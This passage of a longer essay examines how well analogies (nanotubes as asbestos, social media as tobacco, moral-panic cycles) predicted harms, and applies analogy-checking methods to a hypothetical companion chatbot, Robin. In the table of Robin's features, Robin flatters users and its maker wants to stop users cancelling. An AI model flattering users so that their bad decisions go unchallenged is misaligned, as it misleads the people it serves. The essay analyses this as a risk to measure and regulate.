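Carbon nanotubes are microscopic cylinders of carbon that manufacturers value for their strength and conductivity. In the 2000s companies invested heavily in them, assuming they were no more dangerous than graphite because both are made of carbon. But toxicologists saw a similarity to asbestos because some nanotubes are shaped like needles. Breathing in asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest and abdomen.

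Toxicologists had good reason to think that shape mattered more. *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium* (Donaldson, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) explains that decades of experiments on many kinds of fibre had shown the dangerous ones to be long, thin and durable. Chemistry matters mainly because it affects how long a fibre lasts in the body. Immune cells called macrophages swallow short fibres and clear them away. But they can't close around a nanotube longer than about 15 micrometres, and the failed attempt causes inflammation. In the abdomen, long fibres also get stuck at the tiny pores through which smaller particles drain away.

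This explanation also predicted that the asbestos analogy would hold for long, straight nanotubes but fail for short or tangled ones. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested this on mice. According to National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*, they injected two long and two short samples of nanotubes into the animals' abdomens, with long and short asbestos for comparison. The long fibres of both materials caused inflammation and scar-like clumps of immune cells. The short asbestos and the short, tangled nanotubes caused no significant inflammation.

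*A Nano-Mesothelioma False Alarm* (2010) objected that injecting fibres into a mouse's abdomen doesn't mimic a person breathing them in. The Edinburgh team had also been cautious about this. Chemistry World's *Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk* reported at the time that nobody knew whether inhaling nanotubes at typical exposures could harm workers.

Other teams have since run longer experiments on nanotubes and cancer, which Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues (2025) review. The table shows how many rats developed tumours in two of these experiments.

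| Experiment | Rigid nanotubes | Tangled nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Injected into the abdomen (2018): mesothelioma | 51 of 51 | 2 of 41 |
| Put into the lungs (2020): mesothelioma | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Put into the lungs (2020): lung tumours | 9 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

The researchers attributed the two mesotheliomas in the tangled group to chance, because this strain of rat sometimes develops them anyway. In the 2020 experiment, only one of 19 untreated rats had a lung tumour.

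The mesothelioma results fit the asbestos analogy well. The 2020 experiment may have produced no mesothelioma because large fibres move slowly from the lungs to the lining of the chest. In another experiment, a larger dose of rigid nanotubes put into the lungs caused fatal mesothelioma in 18 of 19 rats. Rats that breathed the same type of nanotube for two years developed lung cancer, which partly answers the objection about injections.

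But tangled nanotubes also caused lung tumours, at least as often as the rigid ones did. Donaldson and colleagues had expected compact tangles to act like ordinary particles, which can cause scarring and cancer in the lungs but don't affect the lining of the chest. The 2008 experiment couldn't have revealed the lung tumours because it tested only the lining of the abdomen, as a stand-in for the lining of the chest. Someone who heard only that tangled nanotubes don't behave like asbestos could easily have missed the risk.

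European law now has the same gap. Since 1 May 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2564* (2024) has classified carbon tubes at least 5 micrometres long and at least 30 nanometres wide as presumed human carcinogens. The tangled tubes in the 2020 experiment fall outside this category because they were about 1 micrometre long and 7 nanometres wide.

JBCE, which represents Japanese companies in Europe, had argued for a milder classification that covered only one type of nanotube, partly on the grounds that the chemistry of nanotubes is "completely different from that of asbestos". The chemistry does differ, but the research on fibres gives little reason to think this matters. The European Commission considered objections from industry and found that they did not cast doubt on the scientific assessment.

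All this evidence comes from rats and mice. IARC (2017), the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, rated one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and the rest as impossible to classify. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos, so it may be a long time before anyone knows how well the analogy predicts harm to workers.

### Social media as tobacco

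In June 2024 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called for warning labels on social media like those on cigarettes. Lawyers in trials over social media have also compared it to cigarettes. The comparison suggests that the products are designed to be habit-forming, that they seriously damage many users' health, and that the companies know this.

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early years, when it reached American colleges at different times. In a 2022 paper, the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used these differences to show that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived at their college, though the average change was small, about 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook's timetable determined when students got access, so the result is harder to explain by unhappy students choosing to spend more time online.

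Experiments have produced similar evidence. In a 2025 paper, Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 35,000 American users, some of whom they paid to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Users' emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and by 0.04 without Instagram. But these were adults during an election campaign, and their friends were still online, so the effect might be very different for a 14-year-old whose whole class gave up Instagram.

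Sceptics most often quote a figure from Orben's earlier research. Future reports it as a difference of less than half a percent in adolescents' well-being linked to technology use, about the same as for eating potatoes. The percentage is the share of the variation in well-being associated with technology use, and it corresponds to a correlation below about 0.07.

That figure is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because it averages experiences as different as a video call to a grandmother and a night of being bullied, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Orben herself argues that studies of a technology as a whole are too broad to support firm conclusions, and she advises researchers to study a particular use, in a particular group, over a stated period.

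So far the tobacco analogy seems to have exaggerated the average harm of social media. Smokers are roughly 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, and no study of social media has found an increase in risk close to that. Campaigners also can't easily argue that the worst is still to come, as it was with early smokers. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, but a product that makes teenagers depressed should do so within months or years.

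The analogy may be more accurate about how the companies behave. A company can deliberately make a product hard to stop using even if the product does most users little harm. Evidence about users' mood can't settle whether companies have done this, but internal documents and tests of particular features might.

### Orben's cycle of panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared these children to alcoholics. Orben starts with this study because it resembles current warnings about phones, although many parents today would be glad if their children listened to radio plays.

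Orben argues that such worries follow a four-stage cycle. It begins when a new technology spreads among children while the public is already worried about a problem such as crime or depression, and people connect the two. Politicians can then win support by defending children against an industry, but they leave scientists to find the answers.

Researchers start over with each new technology because they have no shared theory that carries over from the last one. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Later they find that the effects depend on the child's age and on the content, and later still that troubled children may be more drawn to the technology in the first place. Researchers went through these steps with radio and television, and one complained in 1951 that "we seem to go through the same stages".

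In the last stage, a new technology arrives before the research on the previous one is finished. The public, politicians and funders turn to the new one, and the cycle starts again.

Orben's main remedy is for researchers to study what a technology allows people to do, so that findings can outlast the product. For example, a study of Robin's unprompted messages could build on research into social media notifications. She also thinks governments can't wait for complete evidence, because by then a technology may be too much a part of daily life to change easily. She describes one option in which experts recommend rules early while other researchers monitor the results and correct mistakes. She considers it too extreme to restrict every technology until its maker proves it harmless, partly because this ignores the benefits.

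### Does the fear always fade?

Other people draw a stronger conclusion from the same history. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper about psychologists' fear of technology, argues that early concerns have repeatedly proved exaggerated and then inaccurate once a technology became widespread. The Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context* cites Orben when it describes the moral panic over today's technologies as "nothing new". A *moral panic* is a rapid rise in public concern about a perceived threat to society's values. By this reasoning, fears of novels, radio, comics and television came to nothing, so the fear of chatbots probably will too.

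Any estimate of how often fears about new technologies proved right depends largely on which cases people choose. People tend to call a fear a "panic" only after deciding that it was unfounded. Suppose that 20 new technologies caused alarm and eight of them later did serious harm. Someone who studies only the "panics" will look at the other 12 and conclude that every fear was false, even though 40% of the original fears were justified.

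Lists of technology panics rarely include leaded petrol, cigarettes or asbestos, all of which had early critics who turned out to be right. American doctors warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison the public, but companies sold it for decades, and the lead damaged children's brains.

A defender of the argument could reply that lead and asbestos are poisons, and that chatbots are more like radio and television. Narrowing the comparison this way is reasonable, but it leaves only a few cases, and in some of them nobody has shown that the fear was wrong. In Orben's account, most panics end because people start worrying about a newer technology, not because evidence has reassured them. That makes a fading fear weak evidence that the technology was harmless.

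Few parents now worry about television as their own parents did, but researchers are still studying its effects. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* found that boys who had watched violent programmes at preschool age reported more aggression 11 years later. Differences between families could explain this, so the study leaves open whether the early critics were right.

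People can also get used to a harm. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg of the Child Study Association of America listed inventions that had alarmed parents before radio did, including films, the telephone, comic strips and the car. Parents no longer see the car as an alarming novelty, yet road crashes kill more than a million people a year.

In other cases the fear faded because governments acted on it. Children's blood lead levels in the United States fell by more than 90% after the country phased out leaded petrol and other sources of lead. Thalidomide harmed thousands of babies around the world but relatively few in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA official, refused to approve it. Someone who looked only at American births might conclude that her concern was excessive.

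People in the past were alarmed by both harmless and harmful technologies, so public alarm about chatbots is weak evidence that chatbots are dangerous, and dismissing that alarm as a panic is weak evidence that they are safe.

### Why the asbestos analogy did better

The asbestos analogy made the most accurate predictions of the four. The table compares what supported each analogy when people first used it.

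| Analogy | Was the cause of harm in the source well understood? | Was there reason to expect the same cause in the target? | Did its supporters test it early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comics as blight | Yes | No | No, Wertham relied on case studies |
| Games as combat training | Partly | Some, since both involve repetition | No, most long-term studies came later |
| Nanotubes as asbestos | Yes, after decades of experiments | Yes, since some nanotubes are long, thin and durable | Yes, with long and short fibres |
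| Social media as tobacco | Yes | For habit, but not for cancer | Partly, though mostly on adults |

The toxicologists said in advance which nanotubes should not affect the lining of the chest as asbestos does, an advantage that the table doesn't show. If tangled nanotubes had caused mesothelioma as often as rigid ones, other researchers would have noticed that the prediction was wrong. Wertham's comparison of comics to a plant blight could explain any outcome, because a blight can miss some plants. He could blame comics for a reader's delinquency without counting the readers who never became delinquent as evidence against him.

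None of the four analogies gave a good estimate of how much harm to expect in people. Even a shared cause mainly indicates what kind of damage to look for. The amount depends on things like dose and the number of people exposed, which researchers have to measure for the new product.

Four cases can't prove that a shared cause makes an analogy predict well. All four are famous disputes rather than a random sample, and it is easy to see which similarities mattered once the results are known. The tobacco analogy is also too unsettled to score, which leaves one success and two failures. If the one success were due to chance alone, there would still be a one-in-three probability that it was the asbestos analogy.

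Another possible reason the asbestos analogy predicted harm well is that the effects of fibres are easier to study than the effects of comics on children. Researchers can inject fibres into rats and count the tumours, but they can't raise children on crime comics to test for harm. If so, analogies for companion chatbots will be harder to get right however carefully people choose them, because the harms in question are mostly changes in how people feel and behave.

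## Methods for choosing and checking an analogy

A regulator who has to decide about Robin this month can't wait for six months of data on loneliness and must rely on a comparison until then. Historians, forecasters and lawyers have proposed ways to make that comparison less arbitrary. Most take an afternoon or less with pen and paper, but few have much evidence behind them.

### Swine flu and the memory of 1918

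In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May examined how American officials had used history. Too often, officials went straight to the question of what to do, with a past event in mind. Neustadt and May's main remedy is for a group facing a decision to make lists. The group first writes down what it knows about the situation, what is unclear and what it only presumes. When somebody mentions a past case, the group lists the likenesses and differences between then and now. According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), May advised further discussion if people had found fewer than three of either.

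One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. That January, recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people. Neustadt had already studied the affair with Harvey Fineberg, and their chapter *The New Flu* describes what officials had to go on by early March. The table sorts some of it into the three lists.

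| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| One recruit had died and 13 had fallen ill | How dangerous the virus was | Pandemics follow whenever the virus's surface proteins change this much |
| Nobody had found it spreading between people outside the camp | How many recruits had caught it (perhaps 500) | Pandemics come about once a decade, so another was nearly due |
| People under 50 had no antibodies from an earlier infection | Whether it would spread further | One dose of vaccine per person would be enough |

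The resemblance to 1918 was alarming because a similar virus was again spreading among young soldiers. But doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many victims in 1918, and manufacturers could make a vaccine. The recruit who died had also refused to go to hospital and gone on an overnight hike.

Another difference, that the virus had not spread beyond the camp by March, seemed reassuring. However, Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, point out that the 1918 pandemic also started slowly, with an outbreak at an army fort in April but no widespread outbreaks until late summer. So people can list a difference correctly and still misjudge its importance. Listing differences doesn't replace Bartha's requirement of a link between the shared features and the conclusion. May's minimum of three has the same weakness, because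 Robin and a sleeping pill easily meet it with quick relief, monthly cost and night-time use.

In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. Officials halted the programme in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. History News Network mentions reports of 500 cases and more than 30 deaths.

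The affair is a less clear example of an unchecked analogy than it first appears. Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which proposed the programme. He and Millar write that the CDC compared the threat to the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 and deliberately played down 1918, but that someone on the health secretary's staff then raised 1918 with the White House. Sencer lost his job soon after the programme stopped, so he had a reason to defend it. But Neustadt and Fineberg thought that officials with those earlier pandemics in mind would still have gone ahead in some form, so better lists might have changed the plan without stopping it.

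Neustadt and May support their method with case histories rather than tests. Their main success story is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy's advisers examined several comparisons. The comparison with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to order a surprise air strike, and the group dropped less useful parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade. The case shows careful people checking their analogies, but it happened more than 20 years before the book came out, so it doesn't show that using a list makes people more careful.

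### Alexander's question

During the 1976 planning, Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's outside advisers, asked what evidence would make the government change course, and what it would do instead. Nobody gave a proper answer. In the *Reflections* chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking every group of experts this question before a decision.

An answer might have separated two decisions that Sencer had combined, whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. Manufacturers had to start soon, because they grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, but the decision to inject could wait. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that the government could have prepared the vaccine and started injections only after a second outbreak of a stated size. Health officials feared that by then the flu would spread faster than they could vaccinate people.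 Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that two months would have been enough to plan and vaccinate. No second outbreak came, so we can't tell who was right.

Someone who compares the app Robin to a sedative should say in advance what would show that the comparison is wrong. For example, they could agree to drop it if regular users are no lonelier after six months than similar teenagers without the app. The toxicologists who compared nanotubes to asbestos did something similar when they predicted which nanotubes would not harm the lining of the chest.

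A prediction used to test an analogy needs a date and a number, or its author can always ask for more time. It must also contradict what a rival analogy implies. "Some teenagers will open Robin every day" is a poor test of the sedative analogy, because people also talk to friends and play games every day. Even a good test can mislead if the measurements are bad, so one failed prediction is not always a reason to give up an analogy.

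### Several past cases and a fixed rule

Kahneman, who helped develop the idea of the outside view, once worked with a team that was designing a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. The team members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects, who recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Their own project took eight years. The experienced member had known about the other projects when he made his guess but had not used them.

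Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, which appeared in a journal in 2007, use this story to introduce a procedure for getting such knowledge out of experts:

1. An organiser writes a short description of the situation and, if possible, a list of ways it could turn out.
2. The organiser recruits at least five people who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many past cases as they can.
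4. The expert lists likenesses and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10 and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The organiser derives the forecast by a rule chosen beforehand, such as taking the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar.

One expert, asked to forecast the outcome of a hostile bid for a telephone company, rated three analogies out of 10 for similarity. A bank takeover got 8, a merger of government agencies got 4, and a merger of two facilities got 3. In the highest-rated analogy, the bank takeover, the bidder succeeded at about the price first offered, so the forecast was that the telephone bid would end the same way.

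Green and Armstrong tried the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already happened and gave the experts three to six possible outcomes for every conflict.

| Source of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| The rule, applied to experts' analogies | 46% |
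| The rule, for experts who recalled only one case | 38% |
| The rule, for experts who recalled two or more | 56% |
| The rule, for experts who recalled two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts who made their own forecasts after listing analogies were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted their analogies. Only 25% of those forecasts were correct, while applying a fixed rule to the analogies would have got 45% right. So a fixed rule seems to help partly by stopping experts from ignoring the analogies they have just listed.

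The evidence is encouraging but thin. It covers only eight conflicts, unaided experts did better on the nurses' dispute, and the 60% figure comes from 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random, and nobody can randomly assign people to remember two cases instead of one. Those who remembered more may have been better forecasters anyway, although experts with long experience of managing conflicts did no better than the rest. The starting point was also low, since Green reports in *The Ombudsman* that unaided experts did little better than novices on conflicts like these.

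The method could help the insurer predict whether Robin's maker will withdraw the app, because people who have worked for toy makers or social networks can recall how such disputes ended. It is less promising for predicting users' loneliness, since few experts will know of a similar app whose effects on users are clear.

A close match can mislead if it has a short record. When US environmental officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, they relied only on a comparison with the British port of Milford Haven. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Other companion chatbots are the closest match for Robin, but most are about as new as Robin.

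Green and Armstrong also tried using all 210 of the experts' analogies instead of only the closest ones. Counting them equally gave 40% correct forecasts, and three ways of weighting them by similarity gave 39% or 40%, all below the 46% from the original rule. This doesn't necessarily mean the regulator was wrong to weight several base rates earlier, because Green and Armstrong wanted the single most likely outcome, while the regulator wanted the expected harm. A one-in-ten chance that Robin is as harmful as a sedative hardly matters when forecasting the most likely outcome, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to let 100,000 teenagers use the app.

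### A newspaper or a law school?

Lawyers for search engines often compare them to newspapers. They argue that both choose what information to give people, and that since the law can't force a newspaper to print something, it shouldn't force a search engine to list a website. Whitney (2018), in *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy*, makes the same argument with a law school in place of the newspaper. Law schools also choose what information to give people when they invite employers to recruitment fairs, yet the law can make them admit military recruiters. By that comparison, the law could also make a search engine list a website.

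The replacement test is to keep the stated reason, find another source for the analogy that fits that reason equally well, and see whether the verdict reverses. If it does, the stated reason wasn't enough to support the verdict.

Suppose Robin's maker argues that Robin needs no licence because it gives advice about personal problems, and friends do that without a licence. Therapists also give such advice, and they do need a licence, so the maker has to name something else that Robin shares with friends but not with therapists. It can't be that the advice is free, because Robin charges a monthly fee.

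In a 2014 US Supreme Court case, each side used a different analogy for the same service. Aereo rented small antennas to people who wanted to watch broadcast television online. Crootof and Ard recount in *Structuring Techlaw* that the company compared its service to a home antenna and video recorder, which were legal. The majority compared it to cable television and ruled against the company. The dissenting judges compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, which would put the blame for illegal copying on the customers. The useful way to choose between these analogies is to ask which feature should decide the case, such as Aereo's profit from other people's programmes or the viewer's choice of what to record.

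The test's weakness is that almost anyone can produce a flip by describing the shared feature vaguely enough. Whitney notes that grocery shops also arrange and rank things in ways that convey information. A flip shows a gap in the argument, but the conclusion may still be right for another reason. If the verdict doesn't flip, the tester may not have thought of the right replacement. The support for this method comes from examples like these, not from experiments on whether it improves people's judgments.

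### A separate source for each feature

Crootof and Ard argue that which features matter in an analogy depends on the legal question. A self-driving truck might count as a vehicle under speed limits but as a servant when a court decides whether its owner must pay for a crash. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Pitfalls of Platform Analogies* similarly argues that social media companies should be protected like newspapers only when their choices really resemble a newspaper's.

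People can divide up an app in the same way and look for the best source for each part.

| Feature of Robin | Source | Harm to check for | Main disanalogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A therapist's notes | Leaked secrets | Professional rules bind the therapist |
| Messages it starts | Social media notifications | Compulsive checking, lost sleep | Robin's messages are about the user, not other people |
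| Flattery | A shop assistant on commission | Bad decisions that nobody challenges | Customers know that the assistant wants a sale |
| Monthly fee | A gym membership | Paying for something that no longer helps | A gym doesn't know its members' private worries |

The last row corrects a mistake that is easy to make when comparing the whole app to social media. A social network that sells advertising usually earns more when people stay longer. A gym collects the same fee from members who never visit, and every visit costs it a little. Robin's maker also collects a flat fee, and it pays for the computing power that long conversations use. The company has a clear motive to stop a user from cancelling, but that doesn't necessarily mean keeping her in the app for hours.

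Someone using this method can miss harms that come from combining features, as can a judge who examines an app's design piece by piece. Going through the table again with the features in pairs can help catch these harms. For example, Robin can send a message about Friday's quarrel only because it has a memory and can write first.

Judge Conway used roughly this method, and so does Adam's Law. This shows the method is practical, but nobody has compared its results with those of judging the product as a whole.

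### Robin checked against three analogies

Structured analogies is the only one of these methods that has been compared directly with unaided judgment, and that comparison was on conflicts rather than products. Murphy and colleagues' experiments give some support to writing down a probability for every category. Neustadt and May's lists, Alexander's question, the replacement test and the split into features are only recommendations. They take little effort, so a regulator may as well use them, but a completed table is not evidence of how Robin affects people.

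The regulator knows that Robin remembers conversations, writes to users first and charges by the month. It is unclear whether Robin makes lonely teenagers more or less lonely. The maker assumes that teenagers who use Robin a lot benefit from it. The table compares three sources.

| | Close friend | Sedative | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main likeness | Replies fit what the user says | Relief is quick but wears off | Messages bring the user back |
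| Main disanalogy | The maker profits if she stays | Robin has no chemical effect | Robin has no other users for her to keep up with |
| Loneliness after six months, compared with no Robin | Lower | Higher | About the same |
| Use after Robin stops writing first | Falls a little | Hardly changes | Falls a lot |
| Two weeks without Robin | She misses it but copes | She struggles and feels worse than before she started | She is restless, then loses interest |

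These predictions are simplified, but they differ enough for a trial to tell them apart. Researchers could randomly divide teenage volunteers into three groups. One would use Robin as it is, another would use a version that never starts a conversation, and the third would wait six months before getting the app. The researchers would measure loneliness and time spent with friends at the start and after six months, then ask the first two groups to go without Robin for two weeks.

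The trial would need nearly 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness between two groups. Facebook's measured effect on students' mental health was slightly smaller than that difference. The trial would also need a rule for stopping early if too many users came to serious harm, and it would have to take place somewhere that lets chatbots send such messages to minors.

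Until the results are in, the regulator could let a limited number of teenagers use Robin, with unprompted messages switched off and any harms recorded. This decision holds up fairly well under the replacement test. If Robin is like social media, the messages are a danger, and if it is like a sedative, they add to the temptation. If it is like a friend, the user loses something when the messages are off, but she can still start a conversation. The maker can also switch them back on quickly if the trial shows they help.

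The regulator should also announce what would change this decision. If users were lonelier after six months even without the messages, Robin's maker would have to withdraw the app from minors until it was redesigned. If users were less lonely with the messages and coped well without Robin for two weeks, the maker could restore the messages. It is also quite possible that most users would be slightly better off and a few much worse off. In that case, no single analogy would fit the results, and the regulator would have to find out which users were worse off.

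### Can people judge a new technology without analogies?

Some critics think people should judge a new technology on its own terms instead of looking for the right analogy. Whitney's law school example is a good argument for this view, because if one product fits two analogies that lead to opposite verdicts, something other than the analogies has to decide between them. In free speech cases, Whitney wants courts to ask directly whether protecting search results would serve the purposes of protecting speech. According to a review in Jotwell, Ryan Calo's book *Law and Technology* also argues that intuition and analogy are no longer enough, and offers a four-step method instead.

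Crootof and Ard also warn that a bad analogy can become entrenched. Treaties from 1930 and 1936 applied a rule for surface warships to submarines, requiring them to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. A submarine has no room for extra passengers and can't safely escort a ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, but it technically still binds the countries that signed.

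An analogy can also become entrenched while it is useful. Because people thought of the internet as a place, disability campaigners in the US argued that a law on "places" open to the public covered websites. This made websites more accessible but arguably drew attention away from the rest of the internet's infrastructure.

Crootof and Ard give two reasons why such analogies last. A stable rule has benefits even if it fits badly, and companies develop their products to suit the rule. If legislators classified Robin as a video game, for instance, its maker would design it to earn a good age rating, and the maker of the next companion app would probably do the same. The examples are persuasive, but they don't show how often analogies become entrenched. Another review in Jotwell notes that Crootof and Ard's account of analogies depends on unexamined claims about how legal reasoning works in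 practice.

Crootof and Ard consider analogies irreplaceable for extending the law, but they want lawyers to consider alternatives, admit the limits of the analogy they choose and regularly check whether it still fits. Genevieve Lakier, replying to Whitney for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that aims such as democracy are too general to settle particular cases, and that analogies limit how far judges can follow their own preferences. Lakier argues that a search engine is more like a cable company than a newspaper, because it mainly gives people access to what others say and readers don't assume that it agrees with every result.

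The main difficulty with judging Robin without an analogy is deciding what to measure. A researcher might record loneliness, sleep, school attendance and self-harm, and ignore eyesight and tooth decay. That choice comes from experience with other things that have affected teenagers, not from Robin's code. The researcher is therefore still relying on analogies, but nobody has stated or checked them.

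Neutral definitions have this problem too. Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI cites research in which AI researchers tended to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often defined it by human-like performance. Defining it by human-like performance may lead policymakers to focus on future threats.

This reply defends analogies only as a way to decide what to look for. Once researchers have measured how Robin affects its users, anyone who still argues from sedatives or friendship should have to explain why the measurements aren't enough. The critics are also right that a list of harms based on past cases will leave some out. The 1976 vaccination programme had a system for reporting any illness that followed the injection, which detected Guillain-Barré syndrome even though officials knew of no documented harm from earlier military vaccines against a similar virus.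 Tests of Robin should likewise include space to record problems that no analogy suggested.
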